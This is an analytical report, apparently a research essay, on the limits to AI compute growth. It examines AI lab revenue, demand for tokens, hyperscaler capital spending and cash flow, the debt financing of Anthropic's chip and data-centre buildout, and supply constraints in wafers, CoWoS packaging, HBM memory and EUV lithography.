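The first row is close to Nesov's slow period, and the fourth is close to the recent growth of OpenAI's compute. A modest disagreement about what customers will pay therefore leads to a very large one about growth. The calculation leaves out better algorithms and the spread of AI to new customers, both of which raise revenue without more compute. It also leaves out investors, who can cover a shortfall for some years.

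Recent AI revenue has grown more than fast enough to support continued growth in compute. The combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose 4.6× during 2025, from $6.5 billion to $30 billion, while OpenAI's compute grew about 4.4×. By August 2026 their combined revenue had grown another 3.5× in under eight months, to $105 billion, while their spending on compute was growing 3× to 4× per year.

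These figures warrant caution for several reasons, according to You and Bye. They are annualized, so they extrapolate from a short recent period. When customers buy through a cloud provider, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue and OpenAI counts only its own share, so the sum mixes two accounting methods. Growth may also have slowed within 2026. Revenue nearly doubled in the first quarter, then took about four months to double again, although the dates are too uncertain to rely on.

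The more important doubt is about what caused the growth. You and Bye think that coding agents, which write and test software with little supervision, may have become good enough to be widely useful in late 2025, around the release of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. ChatGPT produced a similar jump, with OpenAI's revenue growing more than tenfold in 2023 before slowing to 3× in 2024. If revenue is rising mainly because people are adopting a product that already works, it will level off once most of them have it. But if each improvement in the models opens up new uses and brings a new round of adoption, revenue can keep rising as long as the models improve. Adoption makes e in the table look higher than it is, and a few years of data are not enough to separate the effect of adoption from the true value of e.

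The loop also still needs outside money. The Decoder's *AI startup revenue hits $80 billion* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic together spend over $30 billion a year more than they take in, mostly because of training. Revenue has to catch up before the capital available for AI runs out, according to a LessWrong post, *Trends in economic inputs to AI*. So far lenders have been willing to lend before that happens. Epoch AI identified nearly $50 billion of debt for a buildout that Anthropic announced when its annualized revenue was under $9 billion, though Broadcom and Google had agreed to bear part of the losses if the payments stopped.

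### Is there enough demand?

If buyers already want more computing power than exists, the industry can sell additional chips as soon as it installs them. In May 2026, Epoch AI compared the number of tokens the world's chips could produce with the number of tokens people wanted.

On the supply side, it imagined that all the Nvidia GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025, about 40% of the world's AI computing power, were running Kimi K2.6, a leading open-weight model. It calculated how long the chips would take to do the arithmetic and to fetch data from memory, then adjusted the result to match 111 real test runs. The answer depends greatly on how much text the model has to read before it replies:

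- With 8,000 tokens of input, the chips could produce 20 billion tokens a second.
- With 25,000, which is typical of coding agents, they could produce 6 billion.
- With 128,000, they could produce only 500 million.

Supply on this measure was growing 3.4× a year.

Demand is harder to measure. Google's token count and an estimate for all providers by the research firm Exponential View had both been growing about 10× a year. To estimate how large demand could be, Epoch AI calculated how many tokens would be needed if all of the roughly 14 million software engineers who use AI daily used it as heavily as staff at Meta and Apple. The result was between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second.

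If demand grows 10× a year and supply 3.4×, the ratio of demand to supply grows 2.9× a year. With an initial supply of 6 billion tokens, the engineers alone would use all of it within five months at the high estimate of demand and in about three years at the low one. Li later found that capacity for long agent tasks grew 4.6× in a year, which narrows the gap but does not close it.

Epoch AI calls all its measures of demand imperfect. Nobody outside the companies knows how many of the counted tokens come from small models, which need far less computing power. Some of the growth came from falling prices and would weaken if prices rose. More efficient models also complicate the comparison, because they make each token cheaper and create new uses. Part of the growth is also front-loaded. About 47% of developers used AI daily in mid-2025, so that share can little more than double, although the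 amount each developer uses has no such ceiling. The estimate is good evidence that the industry could sell more chips in 2026 and 2027, but we can infer little from it about 2031.

### How far revenue can push the limit

Workers worldwide earn about $60 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI, so AI revenue has a lot of room to grow. But AI's share of the economy also has a limit. The revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic already equals about a thousandth of world output. If frontier AI revenue tripled every year, it would equal today's entire world economy in about six years, according to You and Bye. They call this projection very naive, and use it to show that within six years either growth will slow or AI will have reshaped the economy.

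For the limit to keep moving after that, AI would have to make the economy keep growing much faster, because a single increase in output would not be enough. Epoch AI estimates that doubling what people produce in half of all remote-work tasks could raise GDP by 7–10%. If spending on chips is growing 70% a year, an economy 10% larger would let that growth continue for only about two more months. Standard economic models predict growth at least ten times faster if AI replaces most or all human labour. With output growing 30% a year and chips improving at their usual pace, compute could grow 1.7× a year with chip spending at a constant share of the economy. That is well above the slow rates in Nesov's projection but well below today's rate.

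### The record of slowdown forecasts

Forecasters have announced a slowdown before. Lohn and Musser (2022) wrote in *AI and Compute*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, that "the impending slowdown may have already begun". Between 2012 and 2020, the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months, or grown about 11.5× a year. They found that if this trend continued at the cloud prices of the time, the largest model would cost $450 million at the end of 2021 and more than the entire US economy produces in a year by June 2026. If the compute a dollar buys doubled every two years, the model would reach that cost only eleven months later. They also estimated that by the end of 2025, one model would need every GPU in every data centre for three years. The trend therefore had to break within two to three years.

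Lohn and Musser were right that the old trend in training compute would break. It implied a training run of roughly 5×10^30 operations by mid-2026, about 10,000 times the size of the largest one known. But growth has remained fast, at about 5× a year since 2020, and Grok 4 used some 1,600 times the compute of GPT-3. Lohn and Musser also expected progress to rely more on better algorithms and specialised applications. *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning*, a later forecast, lowered its growth rate partly because of their argument.

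Nearly two years later, *Scaling AI* (Lohn, 2023) again found signs of slowing. Lohn noted that the gaps between OpenAI's GPT models had roughly doubled, from 250 days to 500 and then 1,000, and that OpenAI said it was not training GPT-5. Another doubling would have put GPT-5's release in 2028. OpenAI released it in August 2025, less than 900 days after GPT-4.

Market forecasts have been less accurate. In August 2025 the research firm Omdia expected sales of AI data-centre chips to rise from $123 billion in 2024 to $207 billion in 2025, then to only $286 billion by 2030, which is growth of 67% in one year followed by less than 7% a year. Omdia attributed the slowdown to smaller, specialised models and improvements in efficiency, and had already raised the forecast substantially from an earlier one. Its estimate for 2025 looks sound, as third-quarter sales ran at almost the same annual rate,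 according to Epoch AI's data. But the market needed to grow only 38% in 2026 to reach the level Omdia expected in 2030, and Nvidia's AI sales have been growing about 70% a year, according to Epoch AI.

Forecasts of AI use and revenue have been too low. In 2023 the consultancy Tirias Research predicted that the world would generate 20 trillion tokens a year by the end of 2024, and it later put the actual number at 667 trillion, according to I/O Fund's *AI token demand shattering forecasts*. I/O Fund is an investment site and a weak source, but Exponential View's count for 2026 is also about twice what Tirias now expects for 2030. OpenAI and Anthropic underestimated their own revenue too. The Information reported that they "optimistically" projected a combined $85 billion by 2027, and they passed that annual rate by August 2026. Early in 2026 Epoch AI noted that both companies expected slower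 growth that year and that Anthropic might already be slowing, but Anthropic's growth then sped up.

Forecasts that extended the trend were more accurate. In February 2026 Epoch AI projected hyperscaler capital expenditure of $155.1 billion for the first quarter, and Bogaart and colleagues report that the companies spent $156.1 billion. If the trend continues, spending would reach $770 billion in 2026 and exceed $1 trillion in 2027.

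This record is a good reason to distrust any particular date for a slowdown, including Nesov's, but a much weaker reason to doubt that a limit exists. Suppose AI's share of some resource starts at 1% and doubles every year, and every year a pessimist predicts that it will not double again. The pessimist is wrong six times in a row, by which point the share is 64%. The seventh prediction must be right despite the six failures, because a share cannot exceed 100%.

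The forecasts also failed for different reasons. Omdia expected demand to weaken, and it has not. Lohn and Musser argued, correctly, that a cost cannot grow much faster than the economy for long, and Nesov and Josh You now make the same kind of argument. But when the trend broke, growth fell to 5× a year, still far faster than the economy was growing or chips were improving, which gives some support to the case that growth can continue.

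Growing faster than expected also leaves the AI chip market less room to grow later. If it keeps growing 70% a year from its 2025 level, it will reach about $2.9 trillion in 2030, or around 2.5% of current gross world product, for chips alone. Omdia had predicted $286 billion by 2030, which would have left most of that room for the 2030s.

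## How much further investment can rise

The AI chip market can keep growing 70% a year only while someone supplies the money. Most of it has come from the hyperscalers. The asset manager Vanguard gives their capital expenditure by year, along with the "consensus", the average forecast of the analysts who follow them:

| Year | Capital expenditure | Change on the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $97 billion | |
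| 2021 | $131 billion | +35% |
| 2022 | $159 billion | +21% |
| 2023 | $154 billion | −3% |
| 2024 | $241 billion | +56% |
| 2025 | $416 billion | +73% |
| 2026 (estimate) | $777 billion | +87% |
| 2027 (consensus) | $1.1 trillion | +42% |
| 2028 (consensus) | $1.2 trillion | little change |
| 2029 (consensus) | $1.1 trillion | little change |
| 2030 (consensus) | $1.2 trillion | little change |

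On these figures, growth has sped up three years in a row. In a different series, from the investment manager AllianceBernstein's *Proof Pending* (2026), growth peaks at 85% in 2024 and falls to 76% in 2026. But the research firm Visible Alpha expects investment to rise 96%, from $404 billion in 2025 to $790 billion in 2026, according to Gerut (2026), in *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*. Two of the three series therefore show no sign of a peak yet.

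Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. Their combined spending plans for the year rose from about $640 billion in January to $720–745 billion in July, then slipped to $720–740 billion in October because Microsoft cut its plan by $5 billion. Microsoft made the cut because outside companies were late in delivering data-centre capacity. Its finance chief, Amy Hood, said that demand still exceeds supply, according to Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*.

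Amazon has told investors to expect "meaningfully more" spending in 2027, and Google has told them to expect a significant increase. Gerut (2026), in *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*, puts expected 2027 spending by Google's parent company, Alphabet, at $300 billion, up from $200 billion in 2026. Nesov thought a tech giant could put $200 billion into an AI project every two years. Alphabet would spend more than that in one year, although its total covers everything it builds. Forecasters disagree about spending after 2027 but agree fairly closely about 2027 itself. Fitzgerald thinks a total of $1 trillion for the four companies is likely that year, and Visible Alpha's figure for the industry is $1.2 trillion.

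### Saturation or caution?

There are good reasons not to take literally the consensus forecast that spending will stop growing within about a year. Companies give guidance about a year ahead, so analysts have little to go on for later years, and fewer of them publish estimates. The small dip in 2029 may only reflect a change in which analysts contributed to the average. Past estimates have also been far too low. According to AllianceBernstein, capex plans rose by 131% between May 2025 and May 2026. Google had also signed $924 billion of future purchase commitments by the end of September 2026, which would be odd if it expected to stop growing.

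One hyperscaler, Oracle, expects its capital expenditure to peak in its fiscal years 2027 and 2028 (June 2026 to May 2028), according to Ehsan (2026), in *Oracle Just Promised $30 Billion in Free Cash Flow*. But Oracle plans to spend $90–95 billion this fiscal year, only roughly an eighth of the industry total, and it has less cash to draw on than the other hyperscalers.

The flat consensus is therefore weak evidence of saturation. It is more telling that the bolder forecasts also have growth slowing:

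| Forecast of capital expenditure in 2030 | Amount | Average growth from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus reported by Vanguard | $1.2 trillion | 11% a year |
| AllianceBernstein | $1.6 trillion | 20% a year |
| Consensus, if it proves as low as the plans of May 2025 | $2.8 trillion | 37% a year |
| Upper figure from one tech chief executive | $4 trillion | 51% a year |

The chief executive's figure comes from AllianceBernstein and may cover more companies than the others, which would make the implied growth even lower. No forecast in the table shows spending continuing to rise 70% a year until 2030.

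### The ceiling set by the economy

The next table shows how large AI investment would become if it grew 70% a year from $1 trillion in 2027. It compares that spending with world output, assumed to be about $120 trillion in 2026 and to grow 5% a year including inflation, and with the US economy, which should produce about $35 trillion in 2027.

| Year | Capital expenditure | Share of world output | Relative to US GDP |
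|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | $1.0 trillion | 0.8% | 2.9% |
| 2028 | $1.7 trillion | 1.3% | 4.6% |
| 2029 | $2.9 trillion | 2.1% | 7.5% |
| 2030 | $4.9 trillion | 3.4% | 12% |
| 2031 | $8.4 trillion | 5.5% | 20% |
| 2032 | $14.2 trillion | 9% | 32% |

Hyperscaler spending rose from 0.3% of US GDP in 2019 to 1.4% in 2025, and the consensus forecast is about 3% from 2027 to 2029. By comparison, the American telecom boom peaked at 1.2% of GDP in 2000 and the housing boom at 6.6% in 2005, according to *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast* (Slok, 2026). Economic historians usually put British railway investment at about 7% of national output at its peak in 1847.

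If spending grew 70% a year, it would pass the housing and railway peaks in 2029 as a share of the US economy, and in 2032 as a share of the world economy. The US comparison is closer to how economists measured the earlier booms, but it is too strict because the hyperscalers build data centres, sell services and raise money all over the world. This pace of growth therefore probably reaches its limit between 2029 and 2032.

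AI investment could exceed these historical peaks if the returns were large enough, but that would not prolong growth at this pace by much. Investment's share of output doubles about every seventeen months, so if the true ceiling is twice the housing peak, growth lasts about seventeen months longer. If investment in 2027 is $1.2 trillion instead of $1 trillion, every date moves four months earlier.

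Slok calculates that data-centre spending will add about 0.85 percentage points of GDP a year between 2025 and 2027, compared with 0.5 points for housing in its fastest years and about 0.15 for telecom. He warns that this spending could fall as fast as it rose. Housing investment fell from 6.2% of GDP at the start of 2006 to 3.0% in late 2008.

### Compute growth under slower spending

The next table shows how fast compute would grow under several spending paths if price-performance improves 1.3× to 1.4× a year. In the last column, 60% of the initial compute stock is less than a year old, as in the opening section's example, and retired chips are not subtracted.

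| Spending | Compute bought | Compute stock after five years |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | 1.3–1.4× a year | 8–10 times today's |
| Grows 5% a year, with the economy | 1.4–1.5× a year | 9–12 times |
| Grows 25% a year | 1.6–1.75× a year | 17–23 times |
| Grows 70% a year | 2.2–2.4× a year | 58–79 times |

If spending stays flat, the world ends up with about a seventh of the compute that the current trend would produce. If spending grows with the economy, the result is nearly the same. Spending growth of 25% a year would double the compute relative to flat spending, but the total would still be less than a third of what the trend would produce.

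A bust would cut suppliers' revenue more than it would cut compute purchases. If spending fell from 3.1% of US GDP back to 1.4% in two years, the reverse of its rise, it would roughly halve in dollars. But because chips would have improved in the meantime, annual compute purchases would be only 2–16% below their peak, and the total stock of compute would keep growing.

All of these figures depend on chips getting cheaper for the compute they provide, but memory chips became more expensive in 2026. Amazon raised its spending plan for the year from $200 billion to $220 billion, which its chief executive, Andy Jassy, attributed mainly to memory costs, according to *Amazon delivers disappointing 3Q results and offers cautious outlook for holiday period* (D'Innocenzio, 2026). Amazon spent $128 billion in 2025, so as much as a fifth of its planned increase over 2025 may go to higher prices rather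 than additional compute.

### Spending has outgrown cash flow

The hyperscalers' own cash will limit their investment long before the economy does. Operating cash flow is the cash a company's business brings in before it invests, and free cash flow is what remains after capital expenditure. For years the hyperscalers could increase capital expenditure by using a larger share of their operating cash flow, but that share cannot rise forever.

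Amazon already invests more than its operating cash flow. Amazon (2026) reports operating cash flow of $168.3 billion and free cash flow of minus $42.4 billion for the twelve months to September 2026. This implies investment of $210.7 billion, or 125% of operating cash flow, up from 89% a year earlier. Operating cash flow grew 29% over the year, which is fast for a company of Amazon's size, but investment grew 82%.

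Alphabet's free cash flow was minus $9.1 billion in the third quarter, and Meta's was minus $2.1 billion. The four largest hyperscalers' combined twelve-month free cash flow fell 70% in a year, from $209 billion to $62 billion, according to Fitzgerald.

A rough calculation shows how quickly the gap would widen if spending stayed on trend. The four companies spent more than $515 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Bogaart and colleagues put spending in the last quarter of 2025 at $140.6 billion including Oracle, so the four spent around $640 billion in the year to September. With $62 billion left over, their operations must have brought in about $700 billion. Suppose that grows 25% a year, about as fast as revenue at Alphabet and Meta:

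| Year | Spending at 70% growth | Operating cash flow at 25% growth | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | $1.0 trillion | $0.9 trillion | $0.1 trillion |
| 2028 | $1.7 trillion | $1.2 trillion | $0.5 trillion |
| 2029 | $2.9 trillion | $1.4 trillion | $1.4 trillion |
| 2030 | $4.9 trillion | $1.8 trillion | $3.1 trillion |

The shortfall is manageable in 2027 but very large by 2029. AllianceBernstein likewise expects that the hyperscalers' cash may not cover their spending after 2027. Without outside money, their spending could grow only as fast as their cash flow, and the compute they buy would grow 1.6× to 1.75× a year instead of 2.2× or more.

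### New shares and new debt

AI companies have started to raise outside money on a large scale. Alphabet sold $84.8 billion of new shares in June 2026, including $10 billion to Berkshire Hathaway. SpaceX had raised $75 billion by the end of that month, mainly for AI. Anthropic sold about $81 billion of shares in November in the largest initial public offering on record, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026).

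These three sales raised about $240 billion within a year, equal to nearly a third of what the hyperscalers will spend in 2026. That would still cover less than half of the table's 2028 shortfall. Companies can issue more shares every year, but each sale dilutes existing shareholders, who may object if returns are slow to appear.

Oracle has gone furthest into debt, and its investors seem to want the borrowing to end. In October 2026, when it owed $125 billion and held $36 billion in cash, it announced that it would raise at most another $20 billion before the end of fiscal 2030, half in shares and half in new debt. Its finance chief, Hilary Maxson, called this "the final amount needed to fund the remainder of this cycle". The share price rose 11% in a day, though it remained 49% below its high of the past year. According to Reuters' *Oracle expects to turn cash flow positive* (2026), the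 company expects its free cash flow to turn positive in the second half of fiscal 2028 as capital spending declines.

The cap limits Oracle's own borrowing more than it limits construction. Ehsan points out that Oracle also relies on supplier financing, customers who bring their own hardware and customers who pay in advance. Each of these moves the cost to another company.

### How Anthropic financed chips and data centres

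In November 2025, Anthropic announced a buildout that would cost $50 billion, far more than it could fund on its own. Other companies borrowed nearly that much to build the capacity and rent it to Anthropic, according to Epoch AI, which traced the loans.

The larger part, $34.5 billion, pays for more than 1 GW of Google's TPU systems. The borrower is AI XPV Platform, a company set up only for this deal. It buys the racks, leases them to Anthropic for five years, and repays the lenders from the lease payments. Funds managed by the investment firm Apollo led the lending, together with Blackstone and several global banks. The lenders pay out the loan in about sixteen stages as the racks arrive, so the debt stays roughly in line with the hardware that secures it. They should have paid out about $24 billion by summer 2027.

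The debt has three tranches, or layers, with different interest rates and different places in the queue for repayment:

| Tranche | Amount | Interest | Repayment | Backing from Broadcom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US government bonds | before B | yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | before B | yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | after A1 and A2 | no |

Broadcom supplies the TPUs and so gains from the deal. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or have the racks sold. It then covers what the A1 and A2 lenders are still owed, up to a reported $29 billion. Lenders in the B tranche can be repaid only from Anthropic's payments and whatever remains from selling the racks after the other lenders are repaid. They charge 2.75 percentage points more than the A2 lenders. Epoch AI treats this gap as an upper limit on the value of Broadcom's backing,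 because part of it compensates the B lenders for being repaid after the others.

The data centres have a separate set of loans. Five project companies borrowed $15.2 billion to build 1.43 GW of capacity, which the cloud company Fluidstack will rent and pass on to Anthropic:

| Site | Capacity | Debt |
|---|---|---|
| Lake Mariner | 378 MW | $3.2 billion |
| Barber Lake | 207 MW | $1.7 billion |
| Abernathy | 168 MW | $1.3 billion |
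| River Bend | 245 MW | $3.3 billion |
| Meridian Arc | 430 MW | $5.7 billion |

Google provides the backing at Lake Mariner, for example, where the developer TeraWulf has promised to finish the buildings and Fluidstack will rent them for an initial ten years. If Fluidstack stops paying, Google can either pay the missing rent and take over the lease, or pay to end the lease, in which case the money goes towards the debt. In return, Google received rights to acquire TeraWulf shares. The lenders still charge 7.75% interest, probably because construction may run late and Google's promise is conditional and only takes effect once a lease begins.

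These details support Epoch AI's conclusion that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit. Lenders arranged much of the money in early 2026, before Anthropic's revenue jumped, and they put up $4.5 billion without help from Broadcom. If the chip debt has to be repaid over five years at an average of 6% and the building loans over ten years at 7.75%, the payments come to about $10.4 billion a year. That is more than Anthropic's annualized revenue when it announced the plan, which was under $9 billion. By May 2026 that revenue had passed $47 billion, and the same payments would take up 22% of it.

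### How far suppliers' credit can stretch

Epoch AI limits its conclusion to the near term. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone want to expand well beyond the deal, which they describe as the start of a platform for more than 20 GW of capacity through 2028. The platform would serve Anthropic, OpenAI and others.

At the price of the first deal, 20 GW of chips would cost up to $690 billion. If lenders wanted the same protection, Broadcom's promises would total up to $580 billion, almost nine times its annual AI chip revenue at the rate of its latest reported quarter. The amount at risk at any one time would be smaller, because customers would already have paid off part of the earlier leases. Lenders would still have reason to doubt that Broadcom could keep such large promises in a crisis. The platform can probably grow to 20 GW only if lenders accept much more of the risk.

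Relying on suppliers to insure their customers is also risky because the guarantees are weakest when they are most likely to be needed. Anthropic is most likely to stop paying if demand for AI collapses, but Broadcom would then be losing its own sales, and the used chips that secure the loans would sell for little. Google's backing has a similar weakness, since Google already has negative free cash flow and very large commitments of its own.

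Outside lending therefore depends more on the hyperscalers' finances than it appears to. Of the nearly $50 billion in Anthropic's case, lenders put up only $4.5 billion, or 9%, without a promise from Broadcom or Google. The amount lent without such a promise is the best indication of how far borrowing can extend the buildout.

These companies also invest in and buy from one another. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $389.9 billion on compute, including $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036 whether or not it uses the capacity (Herrera, 2026, *Amazon shares sink as spending on AI overshadows growth in cloud unit*). Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic and may add another $15 billion. In the second quarter of 2026, Amazon (2026) recorded $53.4 billion of pre-tax income outside its normal operations, mostly because its stake in Anthropic rose in value. If Anthropic's revenue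 disappointed, Amazon could lose rental income and investment gains at the same time.

### The revenue needed to pay for it

Customers eventually have to pay for the chips and buildings, and we can roughly estimate how much from Google's accounts. About 65% of Google's spending on technical infrastructure goes on servers and networking equipment, which it expects to use for six years. The rest goes on data centres, which last from seven to forty years. If the buildings last twenty years and investors earn a 7% return, customers must pay about $170 billion a year for every $1 trillion invested, for as long as the equipment lasts.

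If the industry spends $1.1 trillion a year from 2027 to 2032, about what the consensus implies, these payments reach roughly $1.1 trillion a year by 2032. If spending starts at $1 trillion and grows 70% a year, they reach $5.6 trillion. Neither figure includes electricity, staff or profit. Revenue from the hyperscalers' advertising and ordinary cloud businesses can cover part of the cost, since those businesses use some of the equipment.

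If the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic doubles every year from its August 2026 level of $105 billion, it will pass $1.1 trillion around the start of 2030 and $5.6 trillion in the middle of 2032. That would roughly cover the cost of the equipment even on the fast path, but leave little for anything else. If growth slowed to 50% a year, revenue would reach only about $1.1 trillion in 2032, which is enough for the flat path but about a fifth of what the fast path requires. Whether investment can keep rising therefore depends mostly on revenue.

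### Investor doubts and what to watch

In late October 2026 Alphabet's shares fell almost 13%, their worst one-day fall ever, which erased $500 billion of market value. Amazon's fell about 7% after its results. Investors disliked the spending and the negative cash flow, even though demand for AI was strong. Google Cloud's revenue had more than doubled, and Amazon's cloud sales had grown 39%. But older businesses fell short of expectations, with Google Search growing 12% instead of the 15% analysts expected and Amazon's advertising sales also missing forecasts. These businesses pay for many of the chips, so when they weaken, the companies can invest less without outside money.

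Investors have not turned against AI spending in general. Microsoft's shares rose about 4% after its results in the same week, and Meta's had risen more than 5% a week earlier, although both were spending at or near record levels. Lenders and shareholders appear willing to fund another year or two of growth, and increasingly want to know when the spending will pay off.

If the frontier developers' revenue keeps at least doubling every year through 2028, the equipment can largely pay for itself. If revenue growth slows to 50% a year, investment on the current trend cannot be repaid on time.

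Credit spreads, the extra interest that lenders demand over safe government bonds, should change sooner than revenue. The B tranche's 8.5% rate is a baseline for comparing later deals. If those deals place more debt without a supplier's guarantee at 8.5% or less, lending can grow beyond what Broadcom and Google can back. If the rate rises or the unguaranteed portion shrinks, investment is close to its limit.

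The companies' own spending plans for 2028 will give the clearest indication of how much further investment can rise. By October 2026 several of them had described their 2027 spending in general terms, so similar hints about 2028 should come by autumn 2027, with firmer numbers in early 2028. Plans near $1.2 trillion would match the consensus and slow growth in the compute bought each year to about 1.4× or 1.5×. That growth would stay above 2× if the companies planned to spend $1.7 trillion or more, but the largest would then have to raise roughly half a trillion dollars from investors and lenders in a single year.

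## How many more AI chips the factories can make

Even if companies raise the money to keep their chip purchases on trend in 2028, chipmakers still have to produce that many chips, and they depend on a handful of suppliers that need years to add capacity.

### From wafer to finished chip

Factories make AI chips from wafers, thin discs of silicon on which they build circuits layer by layer. They then cut each wafer into "logic dies", which do the calculations. TSMC makes about 90% of the world's most advanced wafers. It names its manufacturing processes in nanometres (nm), with smaller numbers for denser circuits. Most AI chips of 2025 used 3 to 5 nm processes, and TSMC has since added a 2 nm process.

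The dies need data faster than ordinary memory can deliver it, so SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron stack memory chips to make high-bandwidth memory (HBM). TSMC uses a form of advanced packaging called CoWoS to join the dies and the memory stacks on a thin layer of silicon with very dense wiring.

To draw the finest patterns on a wafer, the factory coats it with a light-sensitive chemical and exposes it to extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light patterned by a stencil-like mask. The Dutch company ASML makes the EUV machines. A 3 nm wafer has about 70 patterned layers, and about 20 of them need EUV. Advanced memory also needs EUV, so a shortage of ASML's machines would limit both logic dies and memory.

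### Packaging and memory ran short first

In March 2026 Epoch AI estimated how much of each input the four largest AI chip designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) had used for their 2025 chips:

| Input | World supply for 2025 production | Share used by the four designers |
|---|---|---|
| Leading-edge logic | 3.2–3.5 million wafers | about 12% |
| CoWoS packaging | 580,000–625,000 wafers | over 90% |
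| High-bandwidth memory | $31.6 billion | over 90% |

To estimate logic supply, Epoch AI divided TSMC's revenue from each process by an estimated wafer price and scaled up the result to account for TSMC's market share. It estimated use from the number of chips sold, the size of their dies and the share of dies that work. It also shifted the dates, because TSMC makes a die about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships and packages it about 8 weeks before. Many of these inputs are uncertain, but errors in them can't explain a gap between 12% and 90%.

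The designers could not have made many more chips in 2025 without more packaging and memory. They could have bought more logic wafers by outbidding phone and computer makers.

The shortage has since shifted from packaging to memory. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes packaging as the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC then expanded packaging capacity, and the four designers' share of it fell to 80–85%. Memory tightened as US designers moved to chips that need more of it, and by the second half of 2025 they were using nearly the entire supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the $30 billion increase in their component spending that year. Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to last through 2027 and the supply of logic to tighten over the next few years.

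Logic chips are already in short supply. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported in September 2026 that TSMC could not meet demand for 3 nm wafers, 2 nm wafers or packaging.

### AI's share of leading-edge wafers

The 12% share explains why AI chip output could grow so much faster than factory capacity. It left room for an eightfold increase without new factories, provided that packaging and memory kept up. Some of that room has been used up since 2025.

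The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5× a year, according to Epoch AI. If the computing power from each wafer grows about 1.35× a year, AI's use of wafers grows about 1.85× a year. TSMC's plans, described below, imply that the total supply of leading-edge wafers is growing by roughly 25% a year. AI's share of that supply would then be about 18% in 2026 and 26% in 2027.

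Other estimates are higher because they count more than accelerators. The research firm Enverus puts the AI industry's share of all EUV exposures at 20–25% in 2025, according to EnergyNow (2026). In a March 2026 interview with Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, the host of the Dwarkesh Podcast cited the firm's projection that Nvidia will have over 70% of TSMC's 3 nm wafers by 2027. That includes wafers for processors and networking chips as well as GPUs, and would be about 30% of all leading-edge wafers.

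Patel thinks AI companies have almost no capacity left to take from phones and computers. This seems inconsistent with an 18% share, but he is mainly describing 3 nm wafers and memory, where Nvidia is already the largest customer. Apple is moving its phone chips from 3 nm to 2 nm, which frees 3 nm capacity for AI now but leaves phones with much of the 2 nm capacity that AI companies will want later. AI companies can therefore still take more capacity from phones and computers, but they cannot use all of it at once.

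### What the suppliers plan to build

TSMC's suppliers have heard its plans for monthly output, according to *TSMC, AI 수요에 첨단 반도체 증산⋯美·日 생산도 확대* (정, 2026). The table combines these plans with ASML's plans and Epoch AI's estimate of 2025 packaging capacity.

| Capacity | Starting level | Planned level | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 nm wafers a month | 120,000–130,000 (end of 2025) | 210,000 (mid-2027) | 1.4× |
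| 2 nm wafers a month | 90,000 (end of 2026) | 110,000 (mid-2027) | 1.5× |
| CoWoS wafers a month | 65,000–75,000 (end of 2025) | 260,000 (end of 2028, under discussion) | 1.55× |
| EUV machines delivered a year | 65 (2026) | 110 (2028, under study) | 1.3× |

Packaging growth has been slowing. Capacity rose about 2.6× in 2024 and 1.9× in 2025, compared with 1.55× a year in the plans.

The wafer figures overstate how fast total leading-edge capacity is growing, because TSMC is converting some 5 nm equipment to make 3 nm wafers. The world made about 280,000 leading-edge wafers a month for its 2025 chips. Adding all the planned 3 nm and 2 nm capacity would bring that to at most 475,000 by mid-2027, or growth of about 1.25× a year.

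TSMC is spending $60–64 billion on new capacity in 2026, according to a report on its October earnings call (张, 2026, *台积电法说会*). Analysts expect it to spend about $75 billion in 2027. The company plans 13 more plants in Taiwan and five or six abroad. New 3 nm factories should start production in Taiwan and Arizona in 2027, and in Taiwan and Japan in 2028.

Memory makers' plans are visible mainly in their equipment orders. Statementdog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), a summary of ASML's July call, reports that machine sales are expected to grow in 2026 by over 75% to memory makers and by over 25% to logic chipmakers. So memory is catching up, but HBM has to share the new capacity with ordinary memory, which is also scarce.

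### When the share stops rising

Suppose AI uses 20% of leading-edge wafers today and its use grows 1.6× a year, about the rate that the packaging plans allow. If the factories did not expand, AI would take every wafer after 3.4 years. Expansion delays this:

| Years from now | AI's share if factories grow 15% a year | AI's share if factories grow 25% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 28% | 26% |
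| 2 | 39% | 33% |
| 3 | 54% | 42% |
| 4 | 75% | 54% |
| 5 | over 100% | 69% |
| 6 | | 88% |

AI would need every leading-edge wafer after just under five years in one case and six and a half in the other. In practice, its share will stop rising earlier, because people will still want phones, and data centres also need ordinary processors and networking chips. If AI accelerators can take at most half of the wafers, they will reach that limit between autumn 2029 and mid-2030.

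Growth in AI chip production then slows from 1.6× a year to between 1.15× and 1.25×, the rate at which the factories themselves expand. If computing power per wafer keeps growing 1.35× a year, growth in the compute added each year slows from about 2.2× to between 1.55× and 1.7×.

### The lithography limit

The factories' own growth depends on ASML. Patel estimates how many EUV machines it takes to produce one gigawatt of AI chips a year, meaning enough chips to fill a data centre that draws that much power. For Nvidia's Rubin generation:

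- A gigawatt needs 55,000 wafers at 3 nm. With 20 EUV exposures each, that is 1.1 million exposures.
- Another 6,000 wafers at 5 nm and 170,000 wafers of memory bring the total to about 2 million.
- One machine exposes about 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time, so it makes about 590,000 exposures a year.
- Two million exposures therefore take about three and a half machines.

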